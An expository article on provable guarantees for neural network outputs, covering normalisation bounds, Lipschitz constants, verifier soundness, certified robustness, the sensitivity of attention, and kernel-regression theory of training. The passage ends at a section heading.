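# Provable bounds on neural network outputs and what safety certificates guarantee

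## What it means to bound a network's output

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its calculations use constants called weights, which are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. A provable bound is a mathematical guarantee about what the network can output. For example, it might guarantee that a controller never sends more than a given voltage to a motor, or that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Some of these guarantees follow from the network's architecture, some from the theory of training, and many from algorithms that analyse a trained network.

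Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. The camera may record pixels brighter than any in the training set. Training does not necessarily constrain the network's output for such images, and an extreme voltage would endanger anyone next to the arm. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the field's annual contest between proof-finding programs. They call formal guarantees essential for certifying autonomous systems and robots, and observe that deep-learning systems largely lack them.

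In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always returns the right answer. Nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats, as Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), because nobody can define mathematically what a picture of a cat is. People can define narrower properties that a good network ought to have, and sometimes prove that a network has them.

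### The network as a function

A proof of the usual kind starts after training has ended. The weights are then constants, and the network is an ordinary function f from n real numbers to m real numbers, made of simple operations in a row. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, z = Wx + b. An activation function then acts on each number separately. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

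ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A network built only from these two operations is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into pieces and f is linear on each one.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, and these need more care, because two of the three common kinds limit the size of the numbers that leave them and the remaining kind does not. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed a layer that takes the n numbers computed for a single example, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

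LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ, where μ = (1/n) Σ xⱼ and σ² = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − μ)²

Training sets the gain γ and the shift β, which stay fixed afterwards. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The original formula lacks this constant, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at about 0.00001.

RMS normalisation (for "root mean square") leaves out the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper substitute. With the same ε added, its formula is:

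RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/n) Σ xⱼ² + ε)

When the inputs have a mean of zero, the two layers compute the same thing except for the shift β. Zhang and Sennrich describe the effect geometrically, as placing every vector on a sphere of radius √n before the gain is applied, ignoring ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as language models that use RMS normalisation.

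The older batch normalisation, from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, has a formula that looks almost identical:

BN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − mᵢ) / √(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ

Here, though, mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of the i-th number across many examples. During training, the software estimates them from a small batch. After training, it freezes them, so the layer becomes a linear transform, as Ioffe and Szegedy note.

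Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation limit the size of their outputs, but batch normalisation in a trained network does not, because its mean and variance are frozen. For example, the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) has mean 3 and variance 4. With every gain at 1, every shift at 0 and ε too small to matter, layer normalisation returns (−1, −1, 1, 1) and RMS normalisation returns roughly (0.28, 0.28, 1.39, 1.39). If the input is multiplied by a thousand, both layers return the same outputs as before. Batch normalisation with a frozen mean of 3 and a frozen variance of 4 also returns (−1, −1, 1, 1) for the original vector, but it returns (498.5, 498.5, 2498.5, 2498.5) for the enlarged one.

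### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let each input range from −1 to 1, so that the possible input pairs form a square. At the corner (1, 1) the output is 2 + 0 = 2, and at (1, −1) it is 0 + 2 = 2. At (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) both units give 0, so the output is 0.

Checking corners settles the maximum here because f is convex: a ReLU of a linear expression is convex, a sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function on a square reaches its largest value at a corner. The minimum is easier still, since neither term can go below zero. The exact range is therefore 0 to 2. (This shortcut fails for networks in general. Once a network subtracts one ReLU from another, its peak can sit anywhere inside the region.)

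The average is a different number. If the inputs are uniformly random over the square, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ has the triangular density (2 − |s|)/4 between −2 and 2, and the mean of the first term is

∫₀² s(2 − s)/4 ds = 1/3

Flipping the sign of x₂ turns the second term into the first, so the second term's mean is also 1/3, and the mean of f is 2/3. We can judge the methods below against these figures. A valid upper bound on this network must be at least 2, and any excess over 2 is slack in the method. Even a perfect bound is three times the average output.

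The same example shows why testing is not enough. Suppose an engineer wants f to stay at or below 1.99 on the square. f exceeds that limit only in a sliver along the right-hand edge, about one part in 400 of the area, so a test of a hundred random points has a 78 per cent chance of missing it. Real inputs usually have many more dimensions. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, the standard toy problem in this field, has 784 pixels. If each pixel may move up or down by one fixed step, there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. A proof covers all of them and everything in between, while testing can check only a tiny fraction.

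### Regions, specifications and verifiers

A proof's *input region* is the set of inputs it covers. For the small network above, this is the square. For an image classifier, it is usually a box around one photograph, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a chosen amount.

A *specification* is the formal statement to be proved, namely that every input in the region gives an output that meets a certain condition. An input in the region whose output breaks the condition is a counterexample. One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. Albarghouthi is among those who think writing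 good specifications is harder than proving them, and the aircraft example supports this, since choosing those numbers requires knowledge of collision avoidance.

A *certificate* is a proof that a network meets a specification, or the checkable result of such a proof. A *verifier* is a program that looks for a certificate. Given a network and a specification, it reports that the network meets the specification, returns a counterexample, or reports that it could not decide.

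A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions and points out that a program can be complete if it only searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none, because a true property has no counterexample to find. Such a program is also unsound, so its "true" answers guarantee nothing. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines completeness more strictly, counting a verifier as complete only if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't real.

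Of the two properties, only soundness is essential to a safety argument, and the annual contest's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct answer in either direction and none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

Verifiers return "unknown" mainly because exact answers take too much computation. The *true worst case* is the network's most extreme output anywhere on the region. Finding it exactly is NP-hard for a classifier's robustness, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) recall in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. In practice, this means that the worst-case running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially. Many verifiers therefore use a *relaxation*, which replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it, and compute bounds on that set.

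The drawback is *looseness*, the distance between the proved bound and the true worst case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "approximation error" and defines it for an upper bound as the bound minus the largest output on the region. Suppose a verifier proves that the small network never exceeds 3, when its largest output is 2. The bound is correct, with a looseness of 1. The output also stays below 2.5, but a bound of 3 cannot prove this, so the verifier has to return "unknown" when checking it. The verifier is still sound, but this single failure makes it incomplete.

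These definitions apply to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. The *deployed network*, which runs on hardware with rounded numbers, is a slightly different function.

### Four claims that sound alike

People use "the network is provably safe" to mean at least four different things. These claims differ in which inputs and weights they cover and in whether they hold without exception.

| Claim | Inputs covered | Weights covered | How firmly it holds |
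|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays in a range | Every input in a region, or every input whatever | Usually one fixed set; in some theory, an average over trained networks | Always, for a fixed network; on average, in that theory |
| The output changes slowly | Every pair of inputs, in a region or anywhere | Usually one fixed set | Always |
| A rule holds on a region | Every input in the region | Usually one fixed set | Always, or with a stated probability |
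| The prediction is correct | Examples with known answers | One fixed set | A measured share of the examples |

An *output bound*, or range bound, consists of two numbers l and u such that l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every input x that the proof covers. Under some technical conditions, the theorem of Ziomek and colleagues covers all inputs, however extreme, and networks trained on any finite training set. But it bounds the expected output of an infinitely wide network, averaged over the random weights from which training starts, so it doesn't guarantee a bound for any particular trained network.

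A *sensitivity bound* limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Formally it is a number K such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v, where the double bars measure length. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function with a single output, on a region without holes or dents, the smallest valid K equals the greatest length of the gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

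K also depends on the choice of region. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports an exact constant of 4.23 for one trained network over all inputs, and 3.32 when every input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The analysis took 6 minutes for all inputs and 5.1 seconds for the smaller region.

Over unlimited inputs, neither of these two claims implies the other. When x₂ is zero and x₁ grows, the small network's output is 2x₁, which rises at a steady rate without limit. In contrast, the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, always has an output between 0 and 1. Multiplying its input by 1,000 leaves that range unchanged, but since Luo and colleagues put the steepest slope of a plain sigmoid at 1/4, the new function has a slope of 250 around zero. A tiny change in the input there moves the output almost from one end of its range to the other.

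The third claim is the general form of the specification. An output bound on a region is one instance of it, and classifier robustness is another. To prove robustness, the verifier must show that the score of the right class minus the highest score among the other classes stays positive everywhere in the box around the image.

Probability can enter such a claim in two ways. It can be part of the property. For example, "the output is at most 1" is false for the small network on the whole square, but it holds with probability 11/16 for a uniformly random input. Probability can also describe the reliability of the method, which may sometimes fail. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls such methods "probably sound".

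Proving that a network's answer is stable does not prove that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" satisfies any specification that requires only a stable answer, however far the input may vary, but it mislabels every image of a dog. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the answer is stable over the input region. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on images with patches added to fool the classifier, joins the two conditions in its formula with a logical "and".

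The usual companion to certified accuracy is *empirical robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack anyone tried. If the verifier is sound and both figures use the same inputs and regions, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues explain this in terms of the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. An attack finds one bad input and so gives a lower limit on the worst loss in the region, while a relaxation gives an upper limit. If an image counts towards the empirical figure but not the certified one, no attack has made the network misclassify it and no verifier has proved it robust. The two percentages alone cannot show whether a better attack would succeed or a better proof would certify the image.

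## Bounded output and bounded sensitivity for a network with fixed weights

Once training has fixed a network's weights, a few lines of algebra can give bounds that hold for every input, without a verifier's search. A normalisation layer gives a bound on the output, and the sizes of the weight matrices give a bound on the sensitivity. The same network can have a small output bound and a very large sensitivity bound, or the reverse.

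### How normalisation limits the output

Take RMS normalisation over n units, leave the learned gain aside for the moment, and write m for the mean of the squared inputs. The squared length of the original vector is nm, and the layer divides every entry by √(m + ε), so the normalised vector z satisfies

‖z‖² = nm / (m + ε) < n

The same inequality holds for layer normalisation, with the variance σ² in place of m, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean before it divides. In both cases z has length less than √n for any input.

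Now let the network finish with a linear read-out w·z + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·z cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. For every input, then,

|w·z + b| ≤ ‖w‖√n + |b|

This formula does not depend on the layers before the normalisation, so the limit is the same however deep or badly trained those layers are, and whatever images the camera supplies.

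For RMS normalisation, the bound is nearly exact. If the earlier layers can produce a large multiple of w, z can point almost exactly along w, which brings the output arbitrarily close to the bound. Such alignment is rare. If z points in a random direction, the root-mean-square size of w·z is only ‖w‖, which is 64 times smaller than the bound for a layer of 4,096 units. For layer normalisation, subtracting the average weight from w before computing its length gives a tighter bound, because the entries of z add up to zero and any part of w that is the same for every unit cancels. With w = (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the original formula gives a bound of 4, although w·z is always 0.

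Learned gains and shifts change the numbers but not the argument. With gains γ and shifts β, the bound becomes

‖γ ⊙ w‖√n + |w·β + b|

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Further layers after the normalisation are also easy to handle. If a vector h has length at most R, then ReLU(Wh + c) has length at most ‖W‖R + ‖c‖. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix, the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Starting from R = √n and repeating this step gives a finite bound at the end of the network, although three later layers with spectral norm 3 already multiply it by 27.

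These bounds hold only for a fixed set of weights. Doubling the read-out weights doubles the bound, and the architecture doesn't limit how large those weights can become during training. Ziomek and colleagues prove that for some networks with layer normalisation, no single bound holds across all the weight settings that minimise the training loss. Their theorem for infinitely wide networks therefore also has to account for the training process.

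### A floor under every token's probability

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to each token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If the last step before the logits is a normalisation, each logit is a linear read-out of a normalised vector, and the range bound keeps every logit between −B and B. For a width of 4,096, B = 30 corresponds to read-out vectors of length about 0.47, including the normalisation's gains.

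A token does worst when its own logit is −B and every other logit is B. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token therefore has probability at least

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(2B))

For V = 50,000 and B = 30, this is about 1.75 × 10⁻³¹. The floor holds for every prompt, but it is hard to think of a use for it. A service that generated 10¹⁵ tokens a day would take about 16 trillion years, on average, to produce a token with that probability.

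A smaller B would raise the floor, but it would also lower the ceiling on any token's probability, which by the same algebra is 1/(1 + (V − 1)e^(−2B)). For the ceiling to reach 90 per cent, B must be at least 6.5, and at that value the floor is 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹. This argument therefore cannot guarantee a higher floor for a model that can assign 90 per cent probability to a token.

The formula gives every token some probability, so no such model meets the specification "this token has probability zero". An engineer who wants to rule out a token has to remove it from the list before the software draws a token.

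### Skip connections, batch normalisation and clamps

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Adding one around a normalisation layer removes the bound, because in x + LN(x) the term LN(x) stays bounded but x can grow without limit. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain many skip connections. The original design normalised after each addition, but by 2020 designs that normalise inside the branch had become more common (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). These compute x + g(LN(x)) for some block of layers g. Each block adds a bounded amount, but the total is unbounded until a final normalisation layer bounds it. A proof therefore has to check that no route from input to output bypasses the normalisation.

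After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear transform, so it does not bound the output, and software can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrix without changing any output. It does have a sensitivity constant, which is the largest value of |γᵢ|/√(vᵢ + ε), where γᵢ is the gain, vᵢ is the frozen variance and ε is a small constant. For example, a gain of 1 and a variance of 4 give about 1/2.

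A designer who needs only an output bound can use a clamp, which takes less computation than any normalisation layer. It replaces f(x) with −B when the output is below −B and with B when it is above B. The designer picks B in advance, in the output's units, and the limit still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the weights. A clamp also never makes a network more sensitive, since its slope is 0 or 1. The function B·tanh(f(x)/B) is a smooth version with the same two properties. The baseline language model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) has a tanh cap of this kind on its logits.

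Kim and colleagues point out that squashing functions become flat at their extremes, which can leave almost no gradient for training. Adding the clamp after training avoids this problem. Neither a clamp nor a normalisation layer ensures that the output is sensible. For example, a lamp shining into a robot arm's camera could still make the network wrongly send the arm the maximum permitted voltage.

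### A bounded output can still change abruptly

Insert layer normalisation, with gains of 1 and shifts of 0, between the running example's linear layer and its ReLUs, and change the read-out weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The linear layer produces x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. These two numbers have mean x₁ and variance x₂², so the normalisation returns x₂/√(x₂² + ε) and its negative. The ReLUs keep whichever of the two is positive, and the read-out restores the sign:

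g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ / √(x₂² + ε)

The output stays strictly between −1 and 1 for every input. The first input doesn't affect the output, because it shifts both units equally and the layer subtracts their mean. The general formula gives a limit of 2, since ‖w‖ and √n are both √2, which is 1 higher than necessary here.

The slope with respect to x₂ is ε/(x₂² + ε)^(3/2), which equals 1/√ε at x₂ = 0. For ε = 0.00001 that is about 316, whereas the original network's slope never exceeds 2. As x₂ moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the output rises from −0.95 to 0.95. Testing could easily miss this steep region, because the slope averages about 1 over the square and exceeds 10 on less than one per cent of the area.

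The same thing happens at any width. At an input with variance σ², layer normalisation with gains of 1 stretches small changes by at most 1/√(σ² + ε). The worst case is an input whose entries are all equal, where the factor is 1/√ε. Kim and colleagues measured change by the largest single coordinate instead of by length, and obtained an upper bound of

max|γᵢ| · (n² − 2) / (n√ε)

For 768 units, gains of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 243,000. They call it loose, and it is large partly because of how they measure change. If change is measured by ordinary (Euclidean) length, the constant does not grow with n.

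The sensitivity bound depends on ε. Raising ε to 0.01 would cut the steepest slope in the example to 10, but it would also shrink the response to small inputs. Setting it to zero removes the bound, because the stretching factor then grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, gives this as the reason that LipsFormer, a Lipschitz transformer design, drops layer normalisation. But Newhouse and colleagues found that LipsFormer's published code sets ε to zero in another normalisation, inside the attention layers, which may make any sensitivity bound impossible.

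### Multiplying the layers together

The standard route to a sensitivity bound goes through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer changes its output by at most ‖W‖ times the change in its input. ReLU, tanh and most other activation functions have a constant of 1. When one layer feeds the next, the constants multiply:

K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

In the original running example, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and multiplies the length of every vector by exactly √2. The read-out (1, 1) contributes another factor of √2, which gives K ≤ 2. The bound is exact here because the network computes 2x₁ wherever x₁ is larger than |x₂|.

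A sensitivity bound gives an output bound if the output at one point is known. At the centre of the square the output is 0, and the corners lie √2 away, so the output cannot exceed 2√2, or about 2.83. The true maximum is 2. Although K is exact, the bound is about 0.83 too high because the output rises at its full slope of 2 only along the x₁ axis, while the corners lie on the diagonals.

Measuring the input by its largest coordinate suits a square better, because every point then lies within distance 1 of the centre. The exact constant is again 2, which would give the exact maximum. But the product rule now uses the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of each matrix, and it gives 2 × 2 = 4. With layer normalisation and ordinary length, the product is √2 · 316 · √2, or about 632, which is twice the steepest slope.

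| Network | Quantity | Formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on the square | Largest output | 2.83 | 2 |
| Original, any input | Steepest slope | 2 | 2 |
| With layer normalisation, any input | Limit on the output's size | 2 | 1 |
| With layer normalisation, any input | Steepest slope | 632 | 316 |

The product is a much looser bound for larger networks. It is calculated as if the change entering each layer pointed in the direction that the layer's matrix stretches most, but these directions seldom line up from one layer to the next. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) describes the product as extremely loose unless training constrains it.

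### From a margin to a certificate

Call the gap between a classifier's highest score and the runner-up the margin. Suppose that K_d is a sensitivity bound on the difference between the winning score and any rival's. Moving the input by a distance r can then shrink the margin by at most K_d · r, so the prediction cannot change within that distance if

margin > K_d · r

An ordinary run of the network gives the left side, and K_d needs to be computed only once. After that, certifying an image takes no more computation than classifying it.

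Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, describe two ways to obtain K_d. The simple one adds the separate constants of the two scores, which assumes that one score falls as fast as it can while the other rises as fast as it can. The tighter one directly bounds how fast the difference between the scores can change. If only a constant K for the whole list of scores is known, Brau and colleagues' version of the theorem uses K_d = √2 · K for ordinary length. The √2 is necessary. For example, a classifier whose two scores are its two inputs has K = 1. At the point (1, 0) its margin is 1, but the nearest tie, at (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 away.

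This works even when K is large, as Losch and colleagues stress, provided the margin is large enough. Dividing all the scores by K turns any classifier with a finite constant into one with a constant of 1, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor, so only the ratio of margin to K matters. That ratio is small for ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but an input change of length about 0.07 reduces it to zero. The other network, with a constant of 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

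Leino and colleagues built the certification test into the classifier. Their network has an extra "cannot certify" output, which scores highest whenever the margin is too small. Training counts this output as a wrong answer, which pushes the network towards larger margins and a smaller Lipschitz constant. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reached 63 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58.

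A network may be steep in one place and flat where the real images lie, so a single constant for all inputs can be larger than those images require. Leino and colleagues prove, however, that if separate local constants certify a finite set of points for one network, then some other network gives the same answers on those points and a single global constant certifies all of them. The proof constructs a function that rises steadily with distance from the decision boundary, but they acknowledge that training may not find it.

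### Layers built to a known constant

If every layer in a chain has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole chain. Most designs for certified classifiers start from this fact and differ in how they keep each weight matrix within the limit.

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Brau and colleagues trace it to Parseval networks, which penalise the size of WᵀW − I, where W is a weight matrix. This difference is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, meaning that it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. But training balances the penalty against accuracy, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, which doesn't guarantee a strict bound.

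A formula can enforce the limit instead, by computing the weights W from an unrestricted matrix θ so that they always stay within it. Spectral normalisation uses W = θ/‖θ‖. In the running example, it divides the first matrix by √2, which leaves an orthogonal matrix. In general, though, it shrinks all directions equally, including those that were already weak, and this reduces the margin. Orthogonal designs avoid this loss. One of them uses the matrix exponential W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. For a 2×2 matrix, it is a rotation by an angle learned in training.

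Spectral normalisation can produce an unsound certificate if the norm ‖θ‖ is underestimated. The usual way to compute the norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and approaches the norm from below. If the software stops early, the constant is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods such as Gram iteration, which approach the norm from above.

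The remaining approach changes the training algorithm. The weights start as orthogonal matrices, and each update moves within the set of such matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters this way. They replaced convolutions, the usual building block for images, with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the picture, both of which preserve length. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to 8 per cent higher than for earlier networks of this family.

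The activation function also affects what a network under the limit can represent. ReLU satisfies the limit but sets every negative number to zero, and a stack of ReLU layers under the limit cannot represent the absolute value |x| without flattening its slope. One remedy is to sort small groups of numbers instead, since sorting preserves a vector's length. Another is a skip connection such as x − 2·ReLU(x), which in one dimension equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The convex potential layer in Brau and colleagues' survey extends this expression to vectors.

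Certified networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about why. Losch and colleagues attribute the gap to constants that are too small for the loss function in use, which make decision boundaries too smooth to fit the data. Rescaling the loss to match the constant improved certified accuracy, even with larger constants. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) attributes the gap mainly to the amount of training data. It constructs classification problems in which a simple rule easily finds an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The simple rule relies on one faint but perfectly informative input, which a tiny change can erase.

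On real images the effect is milder. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy. They also found that Lipschitz networks can be robust on their training images but not on new ones. This is evidence against the idea that these architectures are simply too rigid, though it is compatible with Losch and colleagues' point that a badly scaled loss makes the problem worse.

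### Why attention has no global constant

This method is hard to apply to transformers because of attention, the layer that combines information from different tokens' vectors. For each token, the layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and takes the dot product of that token's vector with every token's vector. Softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the vectors, again multiplied by learned matrices.

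Kim and colleagues proved that no finite K holds for such a layer over all inputs. The argument is easiest to follow when each of the N tokens is a single number. The i-th output is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ)

for some fixed a. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. Its rate of change with respect to xᵢ is a times the variance of the inputs, plus 1/N, and the variance can be as large as one likes. With a = 1 and the inputs 0, 10 and −10, the first output changes at a rate of 67. With 0, 100 and −100 the rate is 6,667. A small nudge to the first token is enough to swing its attention from an even split to one extreme. Yet the output itself always lies between the smallest and the largest input.

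If the inputs stay within fixed limits, a finite constant exists again, but it depends on those limits. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show that, for any given limits, the constant is at most a fixed factor times the square root of the number of tokens. This growth rate cannot be improved for texts of reasonable length. For very long texts, they give a bound that does not depend on length.

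Layer normalisation placed before attention supplies such limits. A transformer that normalises inside every branch, with ε above zero, therefore has a finite constant for inputs of a given length, but that constant is very large. In a 12-layer transformer with two normalised branches per layer and ε = 0.00001, each branch and its skip connection together contribute a factor of 1 + 316, even on the generous assumption that everything else in the branch has a constant of 1. The product of all 24 factors is about 10⁶⁰.

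Kim and colleagues proposed a different attention layer that has a Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It replaces the dot product of two vectors with their negative squared distance and applies the same learned matrix to both. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the bound on the constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In tests on predicting the next character of English text, this version matched the ordinary transformer, with a best test loss of 1.008 against 1.017. Dividing each attention layer by its proved bound, which brings the constant down to at most 1, raised the loss. At six layers it was 1.103 against 1.021, and it took 16 layers to get down to 1.029. However, at a fixed learning rate the ordinary transformer failed to train beyond ten layers, while both modified versions trained at 18.

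### Transformers trained under a sensitivity bound

Luo and colleagues describe how LipsFormer (2023) changes the troublesome parts. It replaces layer normalisation with a layer called CenterNorm, compares the directions of vectors in attention instead of their raw dot products, and gives each skip connection a weight. But it restricts the weight matrices only at the start of training, so the final Lipschitz constant depends on how training changes them.

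Newhouse and colleagues kept the restriction in force throughout. They removed every normalisation layer and the cap on the logits, and divided the attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of its square root. They also changed the skip connections. In the usual form x + block(x), a block with a constant of 1 can double the total at each layer. They used a weighted average instead:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

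where N is now the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does this combination. After every training step, the software brought the weight matrices back under a chosen maximum norm.

This worked well at small scale. A transformer with about two million parameters and a proved Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though according to the paper that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The next model had 145 million parameters and was trained on internet text.

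| Model | Proved constant | Accuracy on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-tuned baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Maximum weight norm 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Maximum weight norm 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Maximum weight norm 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. With a constant of 10²⁶⁴, the proof guarantees an output change below 1 only for input changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴, a number too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. Once the weight norms exceed 1, the blocks' constants do too, and these multiply from layer to layer, so the weighted skip connections no longer help. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the true constant is far lower, since the largest internal value they saw was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Their method did allow stable training without the usual normalisation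 layers, whereas the same architecture diverged without limits on its weights.

More recent designs try to get a Lipschitz constant of 1 from the structure of the attention layer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds its layers from gradient flows, which move each point downhill on a surface. If the surface is convex and the steps are short enough, two points never move further apart, so the layer cannot amplify a difference between inputs. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

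For text, even a small constant may certify against the wrong kind of change, because a reader or an attacker changes whole words, and the vectors for two different words can lie far apart. The model with a constant of 10 keeps each word vector to a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so swapping one word can move the input by up to 2 and the output by up to 20. Brau and colleagues point to work by Abad Rocamora and others that instead measures the distance between texts by the number of edits. With that measure, a single run of the network certifies how many edits can be made to the input without changing the answer.

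## The theorem that one layer normalisation keeps a trained network bounded

An engineer can compute the fixed-weight bounds only after training, and retraining may produce different weights and a different bound. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Ziomek and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on the architecture, the training data and the training method. It applies to the average output of infinitely wide networks, and a single layer normalisation is enough to guarantee it. They also prove that a broad class of networks without normalisation has no such guarantee.

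### Training as kernel regression

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps, each of which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take one training example with input x′ and target y′, and let the loss be half the squared error. A step with learning rate η then changes the output at any other input x by approximately

η · (y′ − f(x′)) · Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

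Here ∇f(x) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The function Θ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a correction at x′ also moves the output at x.

The small network from the earlier sections has six weights, four in its first matrix and two in its read-out. At those weights, the kernel between (1, 0) and itself is 4, and the kernel between (1, 0) and (t, 0) is 4t for any positive t. A training step that raises the output at (1, 0) by 0.01 therefore raises the output at (100, 0) by about 1, even if no training example is near that point.

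In a network of ordinary size, the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel at random starting weights approaches a fixed function and stays the same throughout training. That function depends on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights. Roughly speaking, the network has so many weights that each one needs to move only a tiny distance, so the gradients hardly change.

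Lee, Xiao and colleagues used this in 2019 to find out where training ends. Suppose there are n training examples. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and y the list of targets. With a small enough learning rate and enough steps, the average prediction over random starting weights is

E[f(x)] = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

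Statisticians call this formula kernel regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, with weights that make it match the target at every training input. It is also the mean prediction of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of an unknown function. With this formula, we can study the trained network's predictions by studying the kernel. If the kernel grows without limit as x moves away from the data, the prediction can too.

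### Without normalisation, one training example is enough

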